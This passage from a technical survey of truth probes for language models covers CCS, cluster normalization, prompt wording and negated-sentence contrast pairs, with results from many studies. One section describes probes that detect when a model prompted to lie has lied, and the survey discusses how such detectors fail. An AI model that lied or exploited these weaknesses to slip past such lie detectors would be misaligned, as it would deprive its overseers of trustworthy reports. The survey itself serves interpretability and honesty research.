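Laurito and colleagues tested the method on their versions of the added-word and stated-opinion experiments, at layer 24 of Mistral-7B. The table gives the accuracy on sentiment, and the CCS figures are averages over 50 runs.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
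| Random words | Top-component method | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top-component method | 68% | 69% | 85% |

With random words, cluster normalization closed well over half of the gap to the supervised ceiling for both methods. A plot of the contrast differences for "banana" and "shed" supports the explanation above. The first principal component of these differences separated the two words after ordinary normalization, but separated favourable from unfavourable reviews after cluster normalization.

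The results with Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues attribute CCS's 21-point gain to the removal of her opinion. But only a few of the CCS probes had tracked her opinion under ordinary normalization, so most must have failed for some other reason. The top-component method gained just one point from the same clusters, which also suggests that her opinion was not the main cause of its errors.

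Some of the gains may come from dividing by the standard deviation. In the earlier example, where a number varied with both truth and topic, dividing by the overall standard deviation shrank the truth signal from ±4 to ±0.63. Within a cluster of questions on one topic, the standard deviation would be only 2, so the signal would be ±2 after division. Subtracting each cluster's average but dividing every cluster by the same standard deviation would show how much each step contributes.

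### Other models and layers

Laurito and colleagues repeated both experiments on their five other models, reading each one a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers, and at the last layer. With random words, cluster normalization gave higher average accuracy across the six models at all four depths. With Alice's opinion, it usually helped too, but by less. It also tended to help slightly on film reviews without her opinion, perhaps because ordinary reviews also contain distractions.

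Phi-2 was an exception. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, its probes at the layer three quarters of the way through the model did worse after cluster normalization than before. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the other models, but the models' own answers to the same prompts do not support this. Phi-2 classified 68% of the reviews correctly, compared with 51% for Gemma-7B and 50% for Pythia-6.9B. Clusters that line up with the reviews' sentiment would also lower the probes' accuracy, but nobody has checked whether Phi-2's clusters line up this way.

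### A distraction that clustering cannot remove

The experiment with Alice's dislike of companies could not test the method, because the probes were already accurate with ordinary normalization. This is unfortunate, because Laurito and colleagues consider an implied opinion a more realistic test than a random word.

Cluster normalization would probably have failed here even if the probes had followed Alice. Suppose the clusters perfectly separated companies from other topics. Among companies, her answer is always the opposite of the correct one, so each determines the other. If "choice 1" and "choice 2" are correct equally often, both her answer and the truth average to zero within the cluster, and normalization removes neither. Splitting the companies further by her answer would remove both.

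Laurito and colleagues acknowledge the general form of this limitation. Their method corrects for how a question-level feature changes the effect of the appended answer, but not for how it changes the model's representation of truth. If the $syw$ term from the previous section has vector $n$, the contrast differences after perfect clustering would be $2y(t + w\,n)$. If $n$ is longer than $t$ and orthogonal to it, the top component is $n$, so the probe is right for questions with one added word and wrong for questions with the other.

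### Does the pair average contain the correct answer?

Laurito and colleagues state that the method assumes the pair averages contain no information about the model's knowledge of the correct answer. They write that this "seems to be the case in practice" but may deserve a closer look.

Film reviews are a hard case for this assumption because both texts contain the review, and the correct answer is its sentiment. The models can often determine the sentiment before either answer is appended. With the default prompt, Phi-3 correctly classified the sentiment of 94% of the reviews, and Mistral-7B 86%. An activation after the appended answer could still contain the sentiment.

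The assumption is also stricter than necessary. A review's sentiment might well be detectable in the pair averages by a supervised probe without harming the method, because HDBSCAN separates points only by features strong enough to leave gaps between groups. The method would be harmed if the resulting clusters lined up with the correct answers.

The random-word results are indirect evidence that the clusters on Mistral-7B mostly did not separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. If every cluster had contained only one kind of review, normalizing within clusters would have removed the truth signal, and accuracy could hardly have risen to 81%. The random words may have helped by giving the algorithm a more conspicuous feature than sentiment to group by. In a dataset without such a feature, the algorithm might group reviews by sentiment.

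Results on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements, are less reassuring. Under each of three prompt wordings, the average accuracies with cluster normalization were all within one point of those with ordinary normalization. The clusters may have been balanced, but HDBSCAN may instead have put nearly all the pairs in one cluster, which would produce the same pattern.

A researcher could test the assumption directly on any labeled dataset by counting the correct answers in each cluster. Without labels, they could at least read some questions from each cluster and judge whether the clusters differ in topic or wording, or in their likely answers.

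### Gaps, cluster size and balance

The algorithm can find groups based on a distraction only if the distraction separates the texts into distinct groups. Two added words do this well, since each appears in exactly the same form in half of the texts. Text length varies continuously, so it may leave no gap between clusters.

Small clusters cause a different problem. In a cluster of five pairs, each text makes up a fifth of the average subtracted from it. If both answers are equally common overall, all five pairs also have a one-in-sixteen chance of sharing the same correct answer, and subtracting the average then removes the truth signal from the cluster. Subtraction shrinks random noise by as much as the truth signal on average, so these losses need not change which direction stands out. But a standard deviation estimated from five values is typically off by about a third, and dividing by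 it randomly enlarges some dimensions of the activations and shrinks others.

Balance within clusters is the most serious requirement in practice. Laurito and colleagues chose Alice's opinion at random, so about half of the reviews she called positive were favourable. A real expert would be right more often. If Alice were right about 90% of the reviews, separating them by her opinion would create two clusters with a 90–10 split. Normalizing within those clusters would remove 64% of the variance due to truth along with the distraction, and the loss would be greater if she were more accurate.

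### Later tests and alternatives

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on Llama 3.1 8B, using the mathematics problems in which a professor endorses one of two solutions. It did not appreciably improve accuracy over ordinary normalization for either CCS or the top-component method. They did not run it on all their other datasets.

One possible reason is that the pairs do not cluster by the professor's opinion. The prompt states this opinion as a number that differs from problem to problem, whereas Alice always says "positive" or "negative". To group the pairs by whom the professor agrees with, the algorithm would need a strong signal, shared across problems, that the professor's number matches the first solution. The subject of the problem may well have a larger effect on the pair averages.

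Maiya, a co-author of the cluster normalization paper, went back to a single average per appended answer in a later paper on using language models to compare texts, *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They assume that the model's judgement will usually be the most salient feature left after this step. The top-component method agreed with human judgements better than the models' own answers did for every model they tried except the smallest, the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Their probes lost accuracy on comparisons designed to mislead the judge, though less than prompting did. They did not test whether clustering would have helped there.

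Another approach is to keep the distractions and look at several directions. Schouten and Bloem rank directions by how much more the contrast differences vary along them than the activations of the two texts do. If $A$ and $B$ are the normalized positions of the two texts along a direction, this quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] - \mathbb{E}[A^2] - \mathbb{E}[B^2] = -2\,\mathbb{E}[AB],$$

which is the consistency term of the variance decomposition by itself. A standard matrix calculation gives all the directions at once, without random starting points. If one value stands out, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. If several do, the researcher knows that there are competitors.

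On COPA, the dataset about causes and effects, two values stood out at the token of the appended answer. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it separated unpleasant options from pleasant ones, for example guests who went hungry from guests who were gracious. The second direction identified the correct option 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs (68%) and much better than the median run (55%). Reading examples can reveal what a direction represents without truth labels, but it requires human judgement. Schouten and Bloem still used the correct answers to confirm that the second direction tracks truth.

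*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (September 2026) describes a supervised method that computes a direction from multiple-choice questions the model is known to answer correctly. For each question, the method subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from the activation of the right one, then averages these differences over all the questions. On a new question, it picks the option that lies furthest along this direction.

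For contrast pairs, this would mean multiplying each contrast difference by the label $y$, so that it always points from the false text to the true one. The result is $2t + 2yw\,m$. If the distraction is unrelated to the correct answer, $yw$ averages to zero and only $2t$ remains, however long $m$ is and whether or not the distraction forms clusters. A distraction that usually agrees with the correct answer stays in the direction. For example, if Alice is right 90% of the time, $yw$ averages to 0.8 and the direction becomes $2t + 1.6m$.

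## Changing the wording of the question

The wording of a prompt can affect how well an unsupervised probe works, even without inserted words or stated opinions. The 2022 templates were too similar to test this well. Farquhar and colleagues compared three templates that differed more and that a researcher might plausibly choose.

### Three templates for TruthfulQA

The questions came from TruthfulQA, the dataset about common misconceptions. Each prompt contained a question and a proposed answer, chosen at random to be true or false, and asked which it was. The two texts of a contrast pair ended in "true" and "false". The templates differed in what came before the question:

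- The default template had no introduction.
- The literal template began with instructions to interpret each question literally, to "carefully research each answer, without falling prey to any common myths", and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.
- The professor template presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

Farquhar and colleagues copied this wording from TruthfulQA, which had found that it improved the answers models wrote. They wanted a prompt that people might ordinarily use, not one designed to produce a particular result.

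On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default template and better with the other two, especially for the top-component method and k-means. The literal template helped even though it mentions no character, so the improvement did not require the professor. In plots of the top principal components, true and false answers did not visibly cluster with the default template, but they clustered somewhat more clearly with the others.

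The other two models provide weaker evidence. On T5-11B, most results were at chance with all three templates. On T5-FLAN-XXL, k-means did clearly best with the professor template, but the differences were otherwise less systematic than on Chinchilla.

The paper gives two versions of the templates, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between them. The prompt ends with "True or false? The answer is" and a lower-case label in the main text, but with "Is this answer true or false?" and a capitalized label in the appendix. Only the main text's professor template contains a statement that the professor's responses follow, which makes the proposed answers appear to be the professor's own, although many of them are false.

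### A repeat on CommonClaim

Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on TruthfulQA with smaller models, but accuracy varied too much between probes to draw a clear conclusion, and they found many of the questions ambiguous. They switched to CommonClaim, which also contains many statements meant to trick a model. The table shows average accuracy for Mistral-7B at layer 24, with ordinary normalization.

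| | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Top-component method | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Supervised ceiling | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The instructions raised the accuracy of both unsupervised methods by 7 to 13 points but did not improve the model's own answers. CCS's advantage over the model's own answers, which made it attractive in 2022, therefore depends on the template. With the default template, the model's own answers were 6 points more accurate than either method. With the professor template, they were 11 points less accurate than CCS and 14 points less accurate than the top-component method.

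Laurito and colleagues did not expect the model's own answers to get worse, and they offer no explanation. The instructions add a third possible reply, "I have no comment", which may be part of the reason, because the probabilities of "True" and "False" may then reflect the model's judgement less well. The effect also differed between models. The professor template raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's own answers from 69% to 72% and left Phi-2's at 54%.

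### What the unchanged ceiling implies

A supervised linear probe was 81% accurate with all three templates, so the correct answer could be linearly decoded equally well from each set of activations. The unsupervised methods did worse with the default template because they did not recover this information. The simplest explanation is that the instructions changed only how salient truth was.

For example, suppose the contrast differences lie at 1 along the truth direction when the proposed answer is true and at −1 when it is false, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.14. A probe that reads this direction is right 81% of the time. The variance along it is 1 + 1.3 = 2.3. If an unrelated feature has a variance of 4, the top component aligns with that feature, and a probe that reads this component is right 50% of the time.

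Now suppose an instruction doubles everything along the truth direction, including the noise. The supervised probe is still right 81% of the time, but the variance along that direction rises from 2.3 to 9.2, which is more than the other feature's variance. The top component therefore switches to the truth direction, and its accuracy rises to 81%. An instruction that left truth alone and reduced the other feature's variance from 4 to below 2.3 would have the same effect.

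Accuracy with the default template was 66%, not 50%. The top component may have mixed truth with something else, or followed a feature that correlates with truth, such as how plausible an answer sounds. Measuring the variance along the supervised direction under each template would show whether the truth feature became stronger or the other features weaker. Laurito and colleagues report only that, in their plots, the separation between true and false was perhaps slightly closer to the first principal component with the two instructed templates.

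However, Laurito and colleagues trained a new supervised probe for each template, and these probes could have reached 81% accuracy using different directions. Their equal accuracy therefore does not prove that the feature stayed the same across templates.

### Should the wording matter?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that instructing a model to interpret questions literally should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge, because the instruction doesn't change what the model knows about the world. Choosing the most accurate template would require labels, and in their experiment the default template was not the most accurate.

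One could reply that a language model does not necessarily evaluate whether each statement it reads is true, because its basic task is to predict text and people often write false things. With a plain prompt, it may mainly represent whether an answer is common, and it may represent whether the answer is correct only when the prompt asks for care. The instruction would then be part of a proper measurement, just as asking a patient to breathe in is part of listening to the lungs.

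The CommonClaim results count against a strong version of this reply. The default template already asks whether the answer is true, and the supervised probe could read the correct answer from the resulting activations. A weaker version is still possible, in which the model evaluates the answer with or without the instructions but represents the result more prominently with them. The original criticism would still apply, because a researcher without labels would not know which instructions make truth prominent enough.

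Laurito and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that a prompt can make a model simulate someone with different knowledge. They think their cluster normalization had almost no effect on CommonClaim because the knowledge feature itself had changed and there was no distraction to remove.

Three tests could help separate these explanations:

- Train a supervised probe with the professor template and apply it to activations from the default template. High accuracy would indicate that the same feature was present in both and only its salience differed.
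- Replace the instructions with unrelated text of the same length. If accuracy rises just as much, the request for care is not the reason.
- Replace the careful professor with a character who believes common myths. The sign of the probe would have to come from uncontroversial statements, as it did in the experiment with Alice's dislike of companies. If the probe then labels the myths as true, it is tracking the character's beliefs.

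The last test is necessary because a careful professor's answers are mostly correct, so a probe that tracks them looks the same as one that tracks truth. Mallen and Belrose's fine-tuned models avoid this problem because they make systematic errors only when "Bob" is in the prompt. Researchers could use them to check whether an instruction that raises accuracy on ordinary prompts also helps a probe find the correct answer in prompts that contain "Bob".

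### Asking the model to judge

Nobody has run these tests on the TruthfulQA or CommonClaim templates, but a study of supervised probes included tests similar to the first two. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes probes trained on labeled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The researchers presented each statement either alone or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". They used four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks ranged from simple facts to counting cities and arithmetic.

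For simple facts, the direction learned from plain statements was almost orthogonal to the one learned when the prompt also asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. Rewording that request, for example to ask whether a statement is "TRUE or FALSE", produced very similar directions.

Orthogonal directions can carry the same information, as the 20 mutually orthogonal CCS probes from 2023 showed. Testing a probe trained on plain statements with the other prompt is therefore more informative than checking whether the directions are orthogonal. Performance dropped sharply at some layers for simple facts, consistently by a large amount for the counting tasks, and more modestly for arithmetic. Changing the prompt can thus do more than make one fixed truth direction more or less salient, and a similar change could have occurred on CommonClaim despite the equal ceilings.

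The request to judge also made some probes more general. Without it, a layer 25 probe trained on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred poorly to plain factual statements. With it, the probe's average AUROC on those statements was 0.96. This supports the idea that a model represents correctness more uniformly when asked about it. The request did not help probes transfer to the harder counting tasks. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared between different tasks.

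Poulis and colleagues also tested which part of the prompt was responsible. When they removed only the "Answer:" cue, the direction was again very similar to the one from plain statements. When they instead replaced only the question, using "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright.", the direction still changed, though less than with a real request. These control prompts did not make the probes more general, so that benefit seems to require a request to judge, not just additional text.

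After "Answer:", the model must predict a verdict, so the probe may partly detect whether the next word will be "Yes" or "No". This limits what the study implies for contrast pairs, where the prompt already contains an answer. The CommonClaim templates also differ from these prompts because all three ask for a judgement. Directions were similar across requests, so by analogy the templates' truth directions might be similar too. That would favour a change in salience as the explanation for CommonClaim.

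The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* found a similar effect of prompt style in a broader comparison of eight probing methods, both supervised and unsupervised, on 18 datasets with Llama-2-13b-chat. The prompts came in three styles: binary questions like those from 2022, plain statements, and questions with proposed answers followed by "The probability of the answer being plausible is". When the author grouped datasets by how well probes transferred between them, the groups matched the three styles.

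Each style came from a different paper with its own kind of questions, so the wording may not be the cause. The differences in style also didn't prevent all transfer. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes achieved more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset.

### Three ways to ask about a lie

Wording seems to matter less when researchers train a separate probe on labeled data for each version of the question. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained supervised probes to detect whether a model had just lied. After each reply, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about its honesty and read the activation at its answer token. They compared three versions of this question on a range of language models prompted to lie or to be honest.

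| Follow-up question | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Did you lie in the last message? | 0.82 |
| Were you being honest with that response? | 0.79 |
| Was the answer you just gave truthful? | 0.79 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies. Cooney and colleagues describe the differences as small and inconsistent, since the second and third versions did better on some models. The version mattered more for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the scores were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74.

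A truthful "yes" to the first of the three questions means that the model lied, but a truthful "yes" to either of the others means that it did not. A supervised probe can be trained for either meaning because it has labels. An unsupervised probe has none, so this result does not show that it would be equally robust. The researchers also needed labels to find out which question worked best.

### Sentences that come before the question

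Some changes to a prompt should alter a probe's output. For example, if a text states that four children are playing in water, the claim that the children are wet becomes more likely to be true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) compares how probes respond to such premises with how they respond to text that should have no effect.

The prompts used image descriptions and school science questions, and each ended by calling a claim "correct" or "incorrect". The probes included CCS, its unsupervised variant contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), and two supervised methods. CCR looks for a plane across which the activations of the two texts in a pair mirror each other, which makes its training more stable.

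Let $p(h)$ be the probability that a probe gives to a claim by itself, $p(h;q)$ the probability after a relevant premise, and $p(h;q')$ the probability after an unrelated one. The error score for unrelated premises is the ratio

$$E = \frac{|p(h;q') - p(h)|}{|p(h;q) - p(h)|},$$

averaged over many claims after removing extreme values. It would be 0 for a probe that ignored unrelated premises, and 1 if an unrelated premise typically changed the output as much as a relevant one. A second score replaces the unrelated premise with random characters.

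The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on the science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The accuracies are for claims that follow a relevant premise.

| Probe | Premises in training | Accuracy | Error, unrelated premise | Error, random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCR | no | 63% | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| CCR | yes | 87% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | no | 93% | 0.90 | 1.04 |
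| Logistic regression | yes | 96% | 0.58 | 0.52 |

For probes trained without premises, irrelevant text changed the output about as much as relevant text did. This was true even of logistic regression, which is trained with labels and was 93% accurate. Random characters moved its probabilities about as much as a real premise did. So a probe can be accurate on average even though irrelevant text shifts its individual probabilities. An increase in accuracy after adding instructions does not by itself show that the meaning of the instructions caused it.

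Training with premises lowered the error scores, partly because it made the probes more sensitive to relevant premises. For CCR, a supporting premise raised the average probability of a claim from 0.49 to 0.55 after training without premises, and from 0.50 to 0.86 after training with them. Because the error scores are ratios, the effect of irrelevant text may have grown in absolute terms even though the scores fell.

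Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions when it processes further text. In Llama 2 13B, they took a premise described as correct in the text and shifted its activations towards the "false" end of a probe's direction. Claims that followed from the premise then became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and claims that contradicted it became more probable. Directions from both CCR and supervised probes produced these effects. This suggests that the directions play some part in how the model combines statements, even though they are sensitive to irrelevant text.

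### One template or several

A single template can lead a probe astray, but Farquhar and colleagues found no major difference on three datasets between training on one template and training on several. A single template was slightly worse on BoolQ for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but slightly better on film reviews for Chinchilla and on DBpedia for T5-11B. Farquhar and colleagues used one template in their main experiments, and Laurito and colleagues followed them.

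Several templates help only against distractions that differ between them. Suppose a researcher normalizes $K$ templates separately and pools their contrast differences. In template $k$, the contrast difference is

$$d_k = 2y\,t + 2w\,m_k,$$

where $y$, $t$ and $w$ are as in the "Banana" example, except that $w$ can be any unrelated property of the question. The vector $m_k$ is the distraction that this property causes in template $k$. If the vectors $m_k$ are orthogonal to $t$ and to one another, and all have length $\|m\|$, the pooled variance is $4\|t\|^2$ along truth but only $4\|m\|^2/K$ along each distraction. A distraction twice as long as truth would dominate with up to three templates, tie with truth at four, and lose at five.

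Pooling does not weaken the distraction if it points in the same direction in every template, as an inserted opinion might. If the truth vector also changes from template to template, pooling spreads its variance in the same way. Results from Poulis and colleagues suggest this could happen if a researcher mixes plain statements with requests for a judgement.

A stricter approach is to reward agreement between paraphrases directly. EleutherAI included this in VINC-S, its follow-up to CCS. EleutherAI reasons that a logically consistent person would consider two statements with the same meaning about equally likely to be true, so a truth probe should give them similar scores. It compares paraphrases to the altered images that researchers use to train image classifiers, where cropping or recolouring a picture of a dog should not change the label.

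In the example, the truth term adds the same amount to a question's score in every template, while the distraction adds $2w\,\theta^\top m_k$, which can vary between templates. Penalizing this variation would push the weights $\theta$ away from the distraction. But a probe that tracked Alice's opinion would also give consistent scores across paraphrases if they all included her opinion.

The top-component probes for CommonClaim were 66% accurate with the default template and 79% accurate with the professor template. If both were tested on the same claims, they must have disagreed on at least 13% of them. A researcher could have noticed this disagreement without labels, but would not have known from it which probe to trust.

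## Using a negated sentence instead of an appended answer

Researchers can build a contrast pair from a sentence and its negation, such as "Paris is in France." and "Paris is not in France.", instead of appending "Yes" and "No" to the question "Is Paris in France?" Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so CCS works in the same way. Mean normalization subtracts one average from the activations of all the affirmative sentences and another from those of all the negated ones.

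CCS probes trained on pairs of a sentence and its negation have ranged from chance to above 80% accuracy. Researchers can also use negated sentences to test whether a direction that separates true from false affirmative sentences also separates true from false sentences containing "not".

### What differs between the two texts

With an appended answer, the two texts in a pair differ only in the final word, and the probe's input is usually the activation at that word. Much of the difference between the two activations comes from the answer words themselves, and every pair uses the same two words.

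With a negated sentence, the differing word is in the middle, and the probe reads a later token that both texts share, such as "France" or the full stop. "Not" can affect the activation at that token only through information that the model carries forward, which may depend on the rest of the sentence. "Paris is not in France" leaves open where Paris is, whereas "Fifty-one is not larger than sixty-two" means that fifty-one is smaller or equal. Negation can also change other words, as when "The earth orbits the sun" becomes "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

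Let $n_i$ be negation's contribution to the contrast difference in pair $i$, apart from any change in truth. Subtracting the averages removes the mean $\bar n$ and leaves $n_i - \bar n$. This remainder is small if the contribution is nearly the same in every pair, as it tends to be for a fixed final word, and large if it varies with the sentence. The two methods differ in degree, since an appended answer also left a remainder in the "Banana" experiment.

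*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports evidence for reading a model's activations at the answer token. The researchers copied an activation from one claim into the model's processing of another and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. When both claims were affirmative or both negated, this worked about equally well at the last token of the claim and at the answer token. When one was affirmative and the other negated, it worked better at the answer token. The success rate rose from 37% at the last token of the claim to 65% at the answer token for Phi-4 Mini, and from 26% to 83% for Qwen3-8B. These models apparently still represent truth differently for affirmative and negated claims at the end of the claim, but have largely converted it to a common form by the answer token.

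### Low loss at chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS on affirmative and negated sentences about scientific facts and companies. They used activations at the last word before the full stop, taken from three late layers of the 60-layer LLaMA 30b. They normalized the affirmative and negated groups separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

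| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 57% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

These losses are very low compared with the loss of 0.2 for a probe that always outputs 0.4, but the accuracies are close to chance. In layers 56 and 60, the probes gave almost every affirmative sentence a probability near 1 and almost every negated sentence a probability near 0, so they had learned to detect the negation. In layer 52, they learned some other feature equally unrelated to truth.

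Each probe in the table had a hidden layer of 100 units, which allowed it to combine the numbers in an activation nonlinearly. Linear probes did no better, with accuracies of 53% to 56% and losses of 0.002 to 0.004. The paper describes normalization as ineffective on these datasets. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version that Levinstein and Herrmann posted online, says more specifically that normalization failed to hide the negation from the probes with a hidden layer. This qualification matters because, after mean normalization, no linear score can be higher on average for affirmative sentences than for negated ones.

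A small example shows how both kinds of probe could fail. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for sentences about cities and −1 for sentences about companies, and that negation lowers the second number for cities but raises it for companies.

| Topic | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| City | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Company | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

If the topics are equally common, both numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each column, so normalization changes nothing. A linear probe can use the second number to sort the pairs by topic with near-zero loss, as in the earlier example with questions about films. A probe with a hidden layer can detect the negation perfectly by approximating the product of the two numbers, which is 1 for every affirmative sentence and −1 for every negated one.

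Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that logical consistency cannot single out truth even in principle. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1.$$

A probe could thus be perfectly consistent while giving the affirmative sentence the probability that it is true and commonly believed, and the negated sentence one minus that probability. But such a probe must treat the two sentences differently, because if it scored both on being "true and commonly believed", an obscure fact and its negation would both get 0, for a consistency loss of 1. The argument is therefore strongest when a probe can detect which sentence contains the negation, which normalization is supposed to prevent.

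### Why a supervised probe can reverse

Levinstein and Herrmann found a different failure in supervised probes trained on affirmative statements with Azaria and Mitchell's method. The probes classified 81% to 83% of affirmative statements about science correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. When the training data also included the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated science statements rose to only 53% to 60%.

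Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions. They trained supervised probes on Llama 3 8B, using statements about six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and versions of the same statements with "not". Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

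$$\phi = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau s\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only among affirmative statements. Among negated ones, it points the other way.

Suppose $\mu$ is zero, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A supervised probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction from the false ones to the true ones, which is $t_G + t_P = (1, 2)$. Its score for a statement is the first coordinate of the statement's activation plus twice the second.

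| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain. | false | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | true | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe is right about both affirmative statements and wrong about both negated ones. In general, its score for a true negated statement is

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2.$$

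The probe therefore reverses on negated statements if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, performs at chance if they have the same length, and works if $t_G$ is longer.

All three cases occur within a single model. Poulis and colleagues trained supervised probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on affirmative statements about cities, then tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked well on the negated statements.

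The lengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

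*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had already shown a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In plots of the top principal components, the direction from false to true was opposite for statements about cities and their negations in early layers, perpendicular in somewhat later layers, and finally the same.

The early layers may represent close association instead of truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so this feature correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Text probability follows the same pattern. For statements about cities, the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text correlated with truth at 0.85 for the affirmative versions and −0.63 for the negated ones.

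The results depend on the model as well as the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about the same six topics and tested them on negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes failed because the language model represented truth inconsistently, not because the probing method was too weak. But they probed only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B this was around layer 12, where $t_G$ and $t_P$ are about equally long, and a later layer might have given better results.

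### What the pairs cancel

An unsupervised probe trained on affirmative and negated sentences should not pick up the polarity-sensitive direction, however long it is. Let $y$ be 1 if the affirmative sentence of a pair is true and −1 if it is false. Then $\tau = y$ for the affirmative sentence and $\tau = -y$ for the negated one, while $\tau s = y$ for both. After normalization, their activations are

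$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = y\,t_G + y\,t_P, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = -y\,t_G + y\,t_P,$$

and the contrast difference is $2y\,t_G$. The polarity-sensitive direction cancels because it encodes a question-level feature, namely whether the affirmative version is true.

In the example, the contrast differences are (2, 0) for France and (−2, 0) for Spain, so the top component is the general truth direction even though $t_P$ is twice as long. CCS also avoids $t_P$, because a probe that used only the second number would give both sentences of a pair the same probability, which violates consistency. With a weight of 1, its average loss would be about 0.98, compared with 0.07 for the same weight on the first number.

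This is an advantage over supervised training on affirmative sentences alone. A supervised probe gains the same advantage if it is trained on both affirmative and negated sentences, and Marks and Tegmark found that this improved its accuracy on other datasets.

The formula leaves out the sentence-specific effect of negation, $n_i - \bar n$, which does not cancel. The top-component method can find truth only if $t_G$ accounts for more variance than any direction in this remainder, and much the same goes for CCS. This may be why results differ so much between studies:

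- Levinstein and Herrmann's probes performed at chance.
- Bürger and colleagues trained CCS on affirmative and negated statements about five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 82.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between training runs. Supervised logistic regression reached 94.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.
- Marks and Tegmark used affirmative and negated sentences about cities. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, CCS generalized to other datasets about as well as supervised probes did.

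The wording of the sentences may explain part of the difference. Marks and Tegmark always inserted "not" at the same point in "The city of … is in …", so its effect probably varied little. Levinstein and Herrmann's sentences were more diverse, and some were ambiguous, such as the claim that humans have five senses. But Levinstein and Herrmann also used a different model, later layers and a different token, so we can't tell from their results which factor was responsible.

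### Antonyms and other opposites

A word with the opposite meaning can replace "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) distinguishes explicit negation, which uses an operator, from lexical negation, which is part of a word's meaning. In one form of lexical negation, two words contrast with each other but neither is negative by itself.

Marks and Tegmark built such pairs from statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four". The two sentences differ only in the words "larger" and "smaller", which are the same in every pair, so subtracting the averages should remove much of the effect of those words. They left out pairs with equal numbers, so exactly one sentence in each pair is true. Many other antonyms do not guarantee this. For example, lukewarm soup is neither hot nor cold, but a consistent probe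 would have to call one of the two descriptions true.

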